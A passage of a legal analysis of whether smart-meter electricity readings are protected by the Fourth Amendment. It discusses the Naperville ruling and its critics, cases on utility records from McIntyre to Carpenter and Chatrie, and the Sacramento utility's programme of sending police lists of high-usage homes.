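Kanne added that Naperville could have avoided the dispute by giving residents a genuine chance to consent, as many other utilities had. Some legislatures have since required something similar. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering*, a staff report, describes a Colorado law signed in May 2025. The law requires utilities planning to install smart meters in homes to notify customers 90, 60 and 30 days beforehand and explain their right to refuse.

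### Was it a search at all?

The day after the ruling, Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in criminal procedure and computer crime, published his doubts in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* (Kerr, 2018). He objected first to the lack of evidence. Whether the collection was a search depended on how much the readings revealed, he argued, yet the judges treated claims from a complaint and some journal articles as true of every home.

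That criticism of how the opinion reads is fair, but the rules for an appeal at this stage required the judges to assume that the allegations were true. The residents also would not have needed to prove all of them. Under *Kyllo* every detail of the inside of a home counts, so it would be enough to show that the readings revealed when a household got up or left the house. Studies of 15-minute data support that claim, but they give less support to the claim that an observer can reliably recognise every appliance.

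Kerr's more serious objection was that Naperville was measuring how much of its own electricity it delivered, whereas the agents in *Kyllo* had brought a device to a house and scanned it without the owner's knowledge. In cases about undercover agents, such as *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court had held that people who reveal something directly to a government agent have no Fourth Amendment complaint when the agent uses it. The third-party doctrine extends that principle to private companies that pass information on. Kerr therefore thought the court had it "a bit backwards" in counting the absence of a third party in the residents' favour. *Too Smart by Half*, a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog, also found the court's reasoning odd, since a company that provides a service can surely look at the information its customers give it.

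The court's "no third party" answer is a weak reply to this, but its point about choice is stronger. Hoffa could have said nothing to the man who informed on him, while a Naperville resident could avoid producing readings only by living without electricity. The city also recorded far more than it needed to sell power at a flat rate, for which a monthly total had been enough. If the price changes during the day, however, the utility needs to know when each customer used power, which makes Kerr's argument that the city was simply keeping a record of its sales more persuasive.

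Kerr also observed that, under the ruling, the city conducted a search by saving data on each home's power use at short intervals, even though that information had always existed on its network. On that view, a government can begin a search just by changing how it keeps its own records. Kerr was unsure whether the ruling applied *Carpenter* correctly, largely because *Carpenter* itself left so much uncertain.

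### Did the court understate the intrusion?

Franklin criticised the ruling from the opposite direction. She agreed that the collection was a search but argued that the court treated it too lightly when deciding whether it was reasonable. The judges described how readings could reveal sleep, meals and appliance use, but later called the search "minimally invasive" and hardly discussed the special protection that the Fourth Amendment gives the home. Franklin also thought the court gave too much weight to the fact that nobody entered a house. By that reasoning, almost any remote surveillance would be a minor intrusion, including the thermal scan in *Kyllo*.

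She also objected that an ordinary search shows what is in a home on one day, while years of readings show how the people in it usually live. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), where police had tracked a car for 28 days, five justices expressed concern about long-term monitoring even though other people could have seen each journey. The Naperville judges mentioned the city's three-year retention period only in their account of the facts and did not weigh it when they decided that the search was reasonable, although Notice & Comment praises them for considering how long the city kept its records.

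Franklin is less convincing about how much the readings reveal. She writes that meter data can identify the brand of a water heater and the film a household is watching. The film experiment used readings every two seconds, 450 times as often as Naperville's. Its results are a good reason to take the court's warning about shorter intervals seriously, but they provide little evidence of what 15-minute data can reveal.

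Franklin also doubted the value of the city's promise to demand a warrant, because the promise is only a local ordinance. The Supreme Court has held that officials can break local or state law without violating the Fourth Amendment. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), for example, it upheld the conviction of a man whom police had arrested in breach of state law. If Naperville gave readings to the police in spite of its ordinance, Franklin argued, its residents would have no constitutional remedy. Utilities do receive legal demands for customer records. The Californian utility PG&E received 343 in 2017, covering about 125,800 people.

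This goes somewhat too far, because the court relied on the promise in finding the search reasonable and warned that easier police access might change the result. Residents could therefore argue that disclosure to the police had made the collection unlawful, but they might never find out about it. The police could also reply that the utility collected the readings lawfully and that analysing them was not a new search.

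Franklin proposed that no government body, including a city-owned utility, should collect detailed readings from identifiable homes without a warrant or the customer's consent. A city could let people opt out, have an outside company store the data, or combine the readings of many homes. She expected the rule to cause little disruption because publicly owned utilities serve only about 15 percent of American customers. She answered the objection that it would leave those utilities with outdated technology by arguing that the gradual erosion of privacy was the greater danger.

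Notice & Comment argues that the court probably reached the correct result. If a city may sell electricity, the Fourth Amendment should not stop it from reading meters every 15 minutes to make the supply more efficient and reliable. On this view, the most important questions are who outside the utility can obtain the readings and how much evidence they need first. Because the data can be so detailed, investigators should perhaps need more evidence than an ordinary warrant requires.

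Limiting access to the readings is better than restricting their collection. No judge could find grounds to suspect every household in a city, so Franklin's rule would in practice require consent, while a nearby private utility could keep collecting the same readings without it. But limits on access protect people only if Naperville keeps its promise to follow them, and the court provided no way to check that it does.

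### How common smart meters have become

Kerr's last objection was that the court's reasoning seemed to have an expiry date. If collecting the readings was a search only because smart meters were not yet in general public use, the protection would disappear once utilities had installed enough of them. Official figures show how quickly that could happen:

| End of year | Smart meters in the US (millions) | Share of all meters |
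|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 | 4.7% |
| 2017 | 78.9 | 51.9% |
| 2018 | 86.8 | 56.4% |
| 2023 | 128.4 | 76.8% |

These FERC figures include any meter that records use at least hourly and reports it at least daily, so some of the meters take less detailed readings than Naperville's. Smart meters made up more than half of the total when the court ruled in August 2018, and 77.3 percent of home meters by the end of 2023. According to NRECA's analysis of government data, the share in 2024 was 87 percent for cooperatives and 83 percent for the rest of the industry.

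If "general public use" depends on how common a technology is, the court's finding was doubtful when it was made and is now out of date. Such a test would also produce strange results, since the same kind of meter reading might be a search in Boston but not in Houston. At the end of 2023, smart meters made up 90.1 percent of all meters in Texas and three neighbouring states but only 25.4 percent in New England.

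The finding makes more sense if the condition is about who uses the device. In the aircraft case, any member of the public could have flown over the yard and looked down. Customers can often see their own data online, but they cannot look up a neighbour's 15-minute readings, however many homes have smart meters. This interpretation fits Kanne's statement that the general public must routinely use the technology, and it would preserve the protection even if every home had a smart meter. However, he also wrote that the meters were "not yet so pervasive", and a government lawyer could now quote that phrase against householders.

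### Later courts

The residents' group did not appeal further, so the Supreme Court never reviewed the decision. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Courts elsewhere can disagree, and could also point out that Naperville would have won even if collecting the readings had not been a search.

The Seventh Circuit's later ruling in *United States v. Travis Tuggle* (2021) shows how much the spread of a technology can matter. Police investigating drug trafficking had filmed the outside of a man's home for almost 18 months without a warrant, using three cameras on utility poles. A different panel of judges held that this was not a search, partly because cameras were in public use and the events they recorded were plainly visible from outside. The judges were uneasy about this reasoning because people expect less privacy from a technology as they get used to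 it, so a government that adopts each new device discreetly may face fewer and fewer limits. The court later declined to change its position in *United States v. House*, according to FindLaw.

Neither decision overturns *Naperville*. Unlike a pole camera, which records what a passer-by could see, a smart meter collects data about activity inside the home. But a lawyer defending a city's smart meters could cite *Tuggle* to argue that people have come to accept them.

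Other courts have cited *Naperville* in disputes unrelated to electricity. Both the trial judge and the Second Circuit cited it in *Poller*, the case about phone cameras and a parked car. A California court also considered the ruling in a case about a Sacramento utility that searched its customers' data for the police.

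## Police access to records a company already holds

The residents of Naperville objected to the city collecting 15-minute readings at all. In most criminal cases, however, the utility has already measured the power for billing, and the police ask for a copy of the records. American courts long allowed this with little discussion because the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed for bank records and dialled telephone numbers, seemed to cover electricity bills too. Two later rulings on phone location have made it less certain that the doctrine covers detailed readings.

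### One sheet of paper in Nebraska

In *United States v. McIntyre*, Judge Smith (2011) stated the usual rule for the Eighth Circuit. In December 2008, Nebraska State Patrol officers visited David McIntyre's home in Fremont about a missing person. Investigator Jason Sears smelled raw marijuana and had what he described as an allergic reaction. He reacted the same way a month later outside the garage of McIntyre's other home, in Crofton. Sears then asked the local utility, the Cedar-Knox Public Power District, for the electricity records. The manager told him he needed a subpoena. The county attorney issued one, and the manager provided a single sheet summarising about three years of use, which showed a huge jump in November 2008.

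The police cited the sheet, the smell and McIntyre's earlier drug arrests to get a warrant for a thermal scan of the Crofton house. The scan suggested that the garage was using more power than the living areas. The police then got a search warrant and found marijuana plants.

The jump in November was a mistake by the utility, which had added November and December together and labelled the total as November. As with the misleading account of Kyllo's electricity use, the error did not invalidate the warrant, because the defendant had to show that officers had deliberately or recklessly included a false statement. The investigators had no reason to doubt the utility's figures.

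McIntyre argued that the records revealed intimate details of his home, so the police should have obtained a warrant for them, as *Kyllo* required for a thermal scan. Judge Smith rejected the comparison, reasoning that McIntyre had voluntarily conveyed the information to the utility by using power, just as a caller conveys a number to the telephone company. The agents in *Kyllo* had aimed an uncommon device at a house. The judge wrote that the means of obtaining the information was "legally significant", even if the information was similar.

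The data in *McIntyre* were monthly totals, which could show heavy consumption but not when anyone slept or went out. The Seventh Circuit later distinguished the case from *Naperville* because the Nebraska police had obtained the data from a third party. But that third party, Cedar-Knox, was itself a public power district, which weakens the distinction. The difference in detail between the two sets of readings is a better reason to treat the cases differently.

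### A drug agency's subpoena in Alaska

The following year, Judge Fletcher (2012), in *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association*, approved an administrative subpoena from the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Golden Valley is a customer-owned cooperative with about 44,000 meters in and around Fairbanks. In late 2010 the DEA suspected people at three addresses of making and distributing drugs. Its subpoena asked the cooperative for the customers' names, telephone numbers and payment details, including card numbers, and for just over 14 months of power consumption records. A DEA supervisor had signed the subpoena without a judge's prior approval.

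The cooperative refused, citing its policy of keeping members' records confidential. When a federal trial court ordered it to comply, the cooperative did so but appealed. The Ninth Circuit agreed to hear the case because a court could still order the government to return the records.

Golden Valley argued that power use in Alaska commonly goes up and down, so a fluctuating record was not obviously relevant to a drug crime. Fletcher answered that the records needed only to be relevant to an investigation, and that they might clear the customers. How much power a home used compared with others nearby mattered most. He gave the example of a suspected grow house in California whose monthly electricity bills ran from $251 to $687, while the neighbourhood average was $78 to $95.

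The cooperative also argued that the subpoena was too broad. It relied on a case in which the Ninth Circuit had refused to enforce immigration officials' demand for records about unnamed people at a labour camp housing 150 families. Fletcher saw little resemblance between that demand and a request about three specified homes.

Fletcher held that the Fourth Amendment did not require probable cause for the agency's demand, which met the looser standard for administrative subpoenas. The customers' privacy did not change this, because the cooperative owned and possessed the records, which were no more personal than the bank records in *Miller*.

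Fletcher wrote that a company's guarantee of privacy to its customers might justify resisting a subpoena, depending on the circumstances and the type of information. Golden Valley had an internal policy but had not shown any such agreement with its members. Fletcher also contrasted power records with Google searches, which another judge had recognised as personal. He did not state how often the cooperative's meters recorded use. His only example of what power records can show was a comparison of monthly bills, and the argument did not involve an hour-by-hour history of a home.

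### Washington's divided court

States can protect power records more strongly than the Fourth Amendment does. In *Matter of Maxfield* (1997), Justice Johnson found such protection in Washington's constitution, which says that no person "shall be disturbed in his private affairs" without authority of law. Only four of the court's nine justices, including Johnson, accepted that view.

Warner Childress was the treasurer of a public utility in Clallam County and its contact for the police, who had used utility meetings to ask staff to report anything suspicious. In June 1991 he called a drug task force about high power consumption at a garage. According to the officer who took the call, he also said the utility had replaced two transformers there because of the load. Childress had made at least six such calls before. The garage's electricity service was new, so the figures showed no increase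 in use, and an inspection report had said the owners would run pottery kilns there, which use a lot of power. The police requested the records, obtained a warrant and found marijuana. The trial courts convicted Mark and Pamela Maxfield.

Johnson reasoned that electricity is even more necessary to modern life than the telephone. Customers have to reveal their consumption to get it, and they do so only for that purpose. This is nearly the opposite of the reasoning in *Miller*.

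Johnson called the privacy interest minimal and thought the legislature could allow disclosure without a warrant, provided some safeguard remained. A state statute already required police to say in writing that they suspected a particular person and reasonably believed the records would help. But no law allowed the utility to volunteer information.

Justice Madsen cast the fifth vote for the Maxfields, relying on the statute alone and rejecting the constitutional right. In 1994 the same court had read that statute as binding the police but not utility employees. Madsen objected that this reading would let a utility avoid the safeguard by "voluntarily" sending officers a monthly printout. The court threw out the convictions, although five justices thought the state constitution did not protect power records. Madsen noted that courts in Alaska, Colorado and Idaho had also declined to protect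 them under their own constitutions.

Justice Guy, writing for the four dissenters, found it odd that customers of public utilities would have a constitutional right that customers of private ones lacked, and remarked that marijuana growers could use the ruling to choose where to set up. He also argued that a report of high consumption doesn't reveal any particular activity or anything about a person's friends or politics. That was a fair description of what Childress told the police, but readings taken every 15 minutes at the same property might have shown lamps switching on and off on a timer, or a kiln heating for a single firing.

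### Carpenter: when a company's records are protected

Neither federal ruling on power records addressed whether some information might be too revealing for the third-party doctrine to apply. The Supreme Court faced that question in *Carpenter v. United States*. Police investigating robberies at Radio Shack stores obtained records from Timothy Carpenter's mobile phone companies showing which cell sites, or phone masts, his phone had connected to. According to the Court, the records logged his position an average of 101 times a day and placed him within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

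Prosecutors got a court order under a law that required only reasonable grounds to believe that the records would help an investigation, according to Lexipol's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days of the records was a search, for which the police generally needed a warrant.

The majority gave two reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine. A history of someone's movements reveals far more than a list of dialled numbers. Phone users also do not really share that history, because people can hardly live without a phone and, in the words of the official summary on FindLaw, the phone creates the records "without any affirmative act on the user's part beyond powering up".

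The Court called its decision narrow. According to UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States*, the Court said it was not disturbing *Smith* and *Miller*, or addressing other business records that might incidentally reveal location. The ruling therefore did not cover power records.

Justice Alito dissented in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) because he thought the majority had confused a search with an order to produce documents. Officers carrying out a search may go through unrelated papers and sometimes break things, which a subpoena avoids. He noted that orders to produce documents were already common in England by 1623, and he found no evidence that the founders had regarded them as searches. He asked what would become of the demands for records that agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission send every day.

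That history is a good reason for caution about agency subpoenas in general. It is less persuasive when applied to the person the records describe. A phone company that compiles its own files keeps officers out of its offices, but the police learn just as much about its customer.

### Chatrie: two hours of location data

*Carpenter* left open whether police could obtain less than a week of location data without a warrant. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining even two hours of it is a search.

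In May 2019 a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Video showed that he had apparently been talking on a phone as he approached. With no suspect, the police turned to Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. More than 500 million people had switched it on. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to provide data on the phones inside a chosen boundary at a chosen time. It had three steps:

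- Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
- The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, both inside and outside the circle.
- The police picked three of the nine, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie.

The trial judge thought the warrant was unlawful but admitted the evidence because officers had relied on it in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, held that no search had occurred because Chatrie had voluntarily given Google the data. The full appeals court then split seven to seven on that question.

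Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six justices who found that a search had occurred. She thought both of *Carpenter*'s reasons applied at least as strongly here. Location History was more revealing than cell-site records because it was more precise, with about 720 readings a day, and could estimate which floor of a building a phone was on. Police could look back at anyone's movements without first choosing a suspect. Users also treated the record as their own. They consulted it to remember a restaurant or a visit to a friend, and could edit it, whereas few people know that cell-site records exist.

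The government contested the second reason, that users had not truly shared the data. It pointed out that users had to turn on Location History, and that only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan replied that Google prompted people repeatedly and warned many of them that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, without explaining how often Google would record their location. The government had also suggested that the case would be much closer if 80 percent of users had opted in. Kagan saw no workable way to make the Constitution depend on a feature's popularity, since a popular feature could later lose users. Almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending email, requires some choice of this kind. For Kagan, information is not truly shared if the user does not want the company "to see or use it" in the ordinary sense.

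### Why two hours was enough

The government mainly argued that so short a record reveals little. Kagan disagreed on the facts, since a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be highly private. Her broader answer, drawn from *Kyllo*, was that where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies regardless of the "quality or quantity" of the information that officials obtain. The thermal scan in *Kyllo* was a search even though it revealed no intimate details, and the agents in *Katz* had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation.

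A short request also limits police less when they can choose the period from a complete database, because they know when the crime happened and can ask for exactly the hours that matter. Kagan added that a minimum period would invite endless disputes. For example, if police could get six hours of records without a warrant, it would be unclear whether an officer could ask for the morning, wait half an hour and then ask for the afternoon.

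Government lawyers conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would probably be a search, but said Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that whether something is a search cannot depend on what the police find, because they don't know that in advance. She also relied on *Karo*, in which monitoring a beeper inside a house was a search because it could show whether an object or person was there at a particular time.

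### Gorsuch's property theory

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but wanted to abandon the *Katz* test. In his view, nobody knows whether the test depends on the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they ought to expect, and judges are badly placed to determine either. He was equally critical of the third-party doctrine and doubted that most Americans expect no privacy in records kept by their banks, pharmacists or doctors.

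In his separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case, Gorsuch asked instead whether the police had searched something that belonged to Chatrie. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "effects", which he read as personal property. Google's agreement called the data the user's information and let Chatrie edit, export or delete it. Google also promised to protect it from unauthorised access, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. Gorsuch argued that Chatrie still owned the data after storing it with Google, just as a driver who hands car keys to a valet still owns the car.

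### Alito's dissent

Justice Samuel Alito thought the Court should not have decided the case. The good-faith rule would probably keep Chatrie's conviction in place whatever the justices said about searches. Google had also moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and said it could no longer answer such warrants.

On the main question, Alito considered *Miller* decisive. Google used the data for its own business, including targeted advertising, and told users that it might share their information with law enforcement. He distinguished *Carpenter* because the request covered two hours, centred on a public place and concerned a service that people could do without. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of his dissent and wrote separately that she did not object to *Carpenter*, but that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

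Writing only for himself, Alito predicted that the ruling would not stay limited to phone location. He asked whether police would now need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches or payments through Venmo, an app for sending money. Bank records can also reveal visits to a psychiatrist or donations to a political group, yet *Miller* still leaves them unprotected, and the majority had no good answer for this. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* considers the ruling modest and Alito's warnings overblown, but agrees that the Court has not fully explained why bank records and location data differ.

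### Would Chatrie protect meter readings?

*Chatrie*'s holding concerns phone location, and whether it reaches utility data is undecided. None of the five opinions mentions electricity or utilities. Lawyers can only argue from the Court's reasons, and the existing cases leave a gap between two kinds of records:

| Records | Level of detail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *McIntyre*: three years of power use | Monthly totals | Not a search |
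| *Golden Valley*: 14 months of power use | Not stated | No warrant needed |
| *Carpenter*: seven days of phone location | About 101 points a day | Search |
| *Chatrie*: two hours of phone location | About 720 points a day | Search |
| 15-minute readings from a private utility | 96 readings a day | Undecided |

If the police order a private utility, without a warrant, to hand over a month of 15-minute readings for one house, the customer could first argue that the readings reveal activity inside the home. Phone location records matter partly because they can track someone indoors, whereas meter records only cover the home. They can suggest when the house was empty and when somebody returned, which is close to what made monitoring the beeper in *Karo* a search. The utility also keeps past readings for all its customers, so the police can look back at anyone they later suspect.

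The customer also has a strong argument about sharing. People can live without Location History more easily than without electricity, and a smart meter takes readings without any prompt or opt-in. The customer could add that *Chatrie* weakens a key part of *McIntyre*. The Eighth Circuit thought *Kyllo* irrelevant when police obtain records from a company instead of using a device themselves, but in *Chatrie* the Court applied *Kyllo*'s point about quantity to such records. If the readings are protected, police would face the same problem whether they asked for one day or a month.

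The government would reply that the Supreme Court has twice declined to overrule *Miller* and *Smith*. A meter stays in one place and usually covers a whole household, so it cannot show that a particular person visited a clinic or attended a rally. Meter readings are also less like a diary than Location History is, because customers may be able to view them online but cannot normally edit or delete them. The utility also needs the readings to run its business, but that is not decisive, since the cell-site records in *Carpenter* were business records too.

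The government has a better argument when customers pay a rate that changes through the day. They want the utility to use their 15-minute readings because their bills depend on them, which is sharing in something like Kagan's ordinary sense. Customers who pay a flat rate need the utility to know only their total use. But if courts treated the two groups differently, a household's protection would depend on which tariff it had chosen, and Kagan rejected that kind of feature-by-feature rule for phones.

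Gorsuch's approach would probably help fewer customers. Under *Golden Valley*, the readings belong to the utility, so a customer would need a property right from the contract or state law. A binding promise of confidentiality or a right to have old readings deleted could matter a great deal under his theory.

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling extends. NACDL, the national criminal defence lawyers' association, argues that the two reasons form a test for other types of data. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* expects the decision to protect people from other new surveillance technologies but says the outlook on several related questions is uncertain. Lower courts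 may resist extending it. Fallon, a lawyer at the firm Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. *Kurtz* came before *Chatrie*, but search terms can be at least as revealing as meter readings.

The customer has the better argument for 15-minute readings from a home. They describe the home, which the Fourth Amendment protects most strongly, and people have even less choice about creating them than Chatrie had about creating his records. Monthly totals, by contrast, reveal little about daily life, and nothing in *Chatrie* clearly displaces *McIntyre* for those records.

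### What a warrant would have to say

If obtaining the readings is a search, police looking for evidence of a crime would ordinarily need a warrant, and an administrative subpoena like the DEA's would no longer be enough. For one suspected house, an officer would have to show probable cause and specify the address and dates, which is a familiar task. Emergencies could still justify access without a warrant, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted for phone data.

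A request that starts without a suspect is harder to assess, and *Chatrie* left open whether even the warrant in that case was valid. The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each step had probable cause and was specific enough. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the data with what they knew of the crime. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held the second and third steps unlawful because officers, not a judge, chose whose privacy to invade further. The police first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

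Chatrie also objected to the first step because, he argued, Google had to search the records of all its Location History users to find the few inside the circle. Just Security reports that he compared this to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one might contain something illegal. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had already held for similar reasons that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional. The same objection would apply if police asked a utility to find every home whose readings looked like those of a marijuana grower, since the utility would have to examine the readings of customers nobody suspected.

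## Sacramento: a utility that searched its customers' data for the police

For about ten years, police in Sacramento, California, asked the local electricity supplier for lists of homes that used a lot of power, hoping to find people growing cannabis illegally. The supplier, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), is a public body with an elected board. On 20 November 2025, in *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD*, Judge Shelleyanne Chang of the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled that giving police these lists broke a state law on the confidentiality of electricity data. She rejected a separate claim that the programme was an unreasonable search under the California constitution.

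EFF, which brought the case with a private law firm, says that the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) searched the records of 650,000 customers and sent police more than 33,000 tips about homes with high power use. SMUD's main court filing, *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate*, lists five police requests for data by zip code in 2024, near the end of the practice. A single zip code can contain thousands of homes, so even five requests could affect many people.

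### From a zip code to a short list

The city police and SMUD devised the system in about 2014, after a rise in violent crime and dangerous building conditions that police connected with illegal growing. The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* describes how it worked from July 2023:

1. About every three months, a civilian employee of the police cannabis team sent SMUD a series of requests, one for each zip code. They asked for the names and addresses of residential customers who had used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month.
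2. SMUD sent back every customer above that threshold, with each one's total for the month.
3. The employee deleted addresses outside the city and returned the list.
4. SMUD checked the remaining customers for a 12-hour or 18-hour pattern of use and sent back only those who showed one.
5. The employee removed the customers' names, and a sergeant passed the final list to officers.

Growers commonly light young plants for 18 hours a day and mature ones for 12, which is why the police asked for those two patterns. A monthly total cannot reveal either pattern, but SMUD could look for them because its smart meters record use every hour and transmit the readings every four hours.

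SMUD's check for lighting patterns removed nearly everyone from the lists. In October 2023, about 4,800 customers remained after the police department's civilian employee deleted addresses outside the city, and the check reduced them to four. The three rounds in 2024 produced nine, six and nine. The city stressed that its officers saw only these short lists, but SMUD had already given the civilian employee the names, addresses and monthly power use of thousands of other people.

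Officers generally sent a letter to homes that had used less than 8,000 kWh, warning that somebody might be growing cannabis there and allowing 30 days to correct any violation. If nobody replied, they typically asked SMUD for newer data. If a home had used more than 8,000 kWh, or officers had dealt with its owner or tenant before, they investigated further and applied for a search warrant if they found probable cause.

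Some earlier requests were cruder. In a November 2015 email included in EFF's *Stipulation re Voluminous Evidence* (2025), the county sheriff's department asked SMUD for "another list of high power usage residences". The department had entered "High Watts User/Possible indoor marijuana grows" in the space for a customer's name on SMUD's request form.

### What 2,800 kWh can show

A home that uses 2,800 kWh in a 30-day month (720 hours) draws an average of 3.9 kW. If it used all that electricity during 12 hours a day, it would draw 7.8 kW during those hours. The table gives the same calculation for two other levels. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that the threshold was 7,000 kWh in 2014, and that the police generally skipped the warning letter above 8,000 kWh.

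| Use in 30 days | Average if constant | If used 18 hours a day | If used 12 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 kWh | 3.9 kW | 5.2 kW | 7.8 kW |
| 7,000 kWh | 9.7 kW | 13.0 kW | 19.4 kW |
| 8,000 kWh | 11.1 kW | 14.8 kW | 22.2 kW |

The monthly total is the same across each row, so it cannot distinguish a grower's lamps from a heating system that runs day and night. An electric heating system drawing a steady 4 kW would use 2,880 kWh a month and put its owner on the first list. According to the city, police lowered the threshold because growers were using more efficient equipment to avoid detection. But a lower threshold also captures more large or electrically heated homes.

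Hourly readings are much better at telling these homes apart. Lamps on a timer would produce about twelve high readings followed by about twelve low ones, whereas constant heating would produce fairly even readings. But air conditioning that runs from late morning until late evening could also produce a long block of high use. The residents who sued listed innocent explanations for homes that SMUD had flagged, including a heated swimming pool, cryptocurrency mining and Christmas lights.

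One of those residents was Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor who lives with his elderly mother. Nguyen (2025) swore in *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate* that nobody in the household had ever grown cannabis. A spinal cord injury limits his movement and his body's ability to regulate its temperature. He charges an electric wheelchair at home and runs heat pumps or air conditioning almost constantly to avoid serious medical complications.

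In May 2020 two sheriff's deputies came to Nguyen's gate without warning and demanded to search the house. One told him that SMUD had reported high electricity use, and accused him of growing marijuana. When Nguyen refused to let them in without a warrant, a deputy put a hand over his holstered gun, called him a liar and threatened to come back and arrest him. SMUD denied disclosing Nguyen's data, then admitted it a few days later. On a similar visit a few years earlier, a deputy had pushed past Nguyen and searched the house but found nothing.

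The deputies worked for the county, not the city police, and the county was not a party to the case. The deputy who explained the 2020 visit mentioned only how much electricity the home used. A check for lighting patterns might have cleared Nguyen, since his equipment ran almost all the time. But cooling that worked hardest during the day could also have looked like a lighting cycle.

The city's expert reported that 97 percent of the 575 search warrants that began with SMUD requests between 2018 and 2023 led police to illegal cannabis. This high success rate reflects the whole process, including whatever officers learned before they applied for a warrant, and it excludes anyone who received a letter or a visit but no warrant. The figure also needs some caution because the City of Sacramento cites the same report for a different claim, that nearly 97 percent of its investigations into illegal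 growing started with SMUD data.

### "Ongoing investigation"

Section 8381 of California's Public Utilities Code forbids a publicly owned electric utility to share a customer's consumption data with a third party. The exceptions include disclosures that the customer consents to and disclosures that state or federal law requires. SMUD and the city relied on the exception for legally required disclosures. California's public records law generally exempts utility customers' names, addresses and usage from public disclosure, but a utility must provide them in certain cases, including when police request them "relative to an ongoing investigation".

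The law does not define that phrase, and no court had interpreted it. The city argued that it was broad enough to cover continuous investigation of breaches of one particular law, its cannabis ordinance, and that the statute did not require police to have a suspect first. It said that police who already had probable cause could get a court order, which the law lists as a separate way to obtain the data. The city also argued that if the legislature had wanted to require some lower level of suspicion, it could have written that into the law.

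SMUD also argued that only the police could decide what counted as an investigation. If that were right, the condition would barely limit the police, because they could meet it just by claiming that an investigation existed. SMUD's request form already had that claim printed on it.

The history of the law favoured the residents. As the city acknowledged, an earlier draft would have given police the data on request, and the legislature added the requirement of an ongoing investigation before passing it. Several officers had also testified that they began investigating when they received a list. The residents also cited a 2017 decision in which the California Supreme Court held that bulk scans of passing cars' number plates were not records of investigations. The city replied that those scanners recorded every car, whereas its requests aimed to find one specific offence. The purposes did differ,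 but SMUD also had to search the records of everyone in a zip code to find the few homes of interest.

Chang sided with the residents. In a passage EFF quotes, she held that regular requests for customer information across numerous zip codes were not an ongoing investigation when no report or other evidence suggested a crime had occurred. At the hearing, she had called the practice "a dragnet for all the users within a particular zip code", according to EFF's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026). She also found that SMUD knew the requests reflected only the city's general interest in enforcing its marijuana laws.

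Chang's reading is better because, under the city's, an investigation into a common offence would never end, and the word "ongoing" would exclude almost nothing. On the same basis, police could say the whole population was under investigation for tax fraud. Chang's reading still lets police act on fairly weak evidence, since a report about one house could be enough to begin an investigation.

SMUD also argued that it owned the data, that customers had consented through its privacy policy, and that the First Amendment protected its right to share information with other public bodies. EFF notes that the judge accepted none of these arguments. SMUD said that anyone worried about privacy could switch to a traditional meter for about $145 and then $14 a month. Only about 700 customers have one. A traditional meter would have hidden when a household used power, but SMUD reads these meters every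 three months, so heavy use could still have attracted attention.

### Why the constitutional claim failed

Article I, section 13 of the California constitution contains its own ban on unreasonable searches. Chang held that the programme did not violate it, because a single monthly figure for a home's electricity use is not private.

Both SMUD and the city had relied on *People v. Stanley* (1999), a California appeals decision. Police suspected Stanley of stealing power to grow marijuana and, without a warrant, asked a utility to fit a monitoring meter to a pole on his property. The meter showed that far more electricity was reaching the house than he was paying for. The appeals court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the quantity of power delivered to them, because that figure could not reveal whether they were using the power to fire pottery or to grow orchids,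 tomatoes or marijuana.

*Stanley* came two years before *Kyllo*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to excuse a thermal scan just because the image was ambiguous. *Kyllo* weakened the reasoning in *Stanley*, although that reasoning still makes some sense for a bare total of power use. The Sacramento city lawyers extended it, arguing that because high use can have innocent explanations, the data revealed too little to be private. By that logic, a false accusation like the one against Nguyen would be evidence that the police had not invaded anyone's privacy.

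EFF thinks the judge misunderstood the main problem, which was that SMUD searched detailed hourly readings at the request of the police and told them what it found. This objection is persuasive because, for every home on a final list, the police also learned that somebody there was using electricity in a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle. That information described activity inside the home, which is why the police wanted it, although the city called it a mere filter that revealed nothing about daily life.

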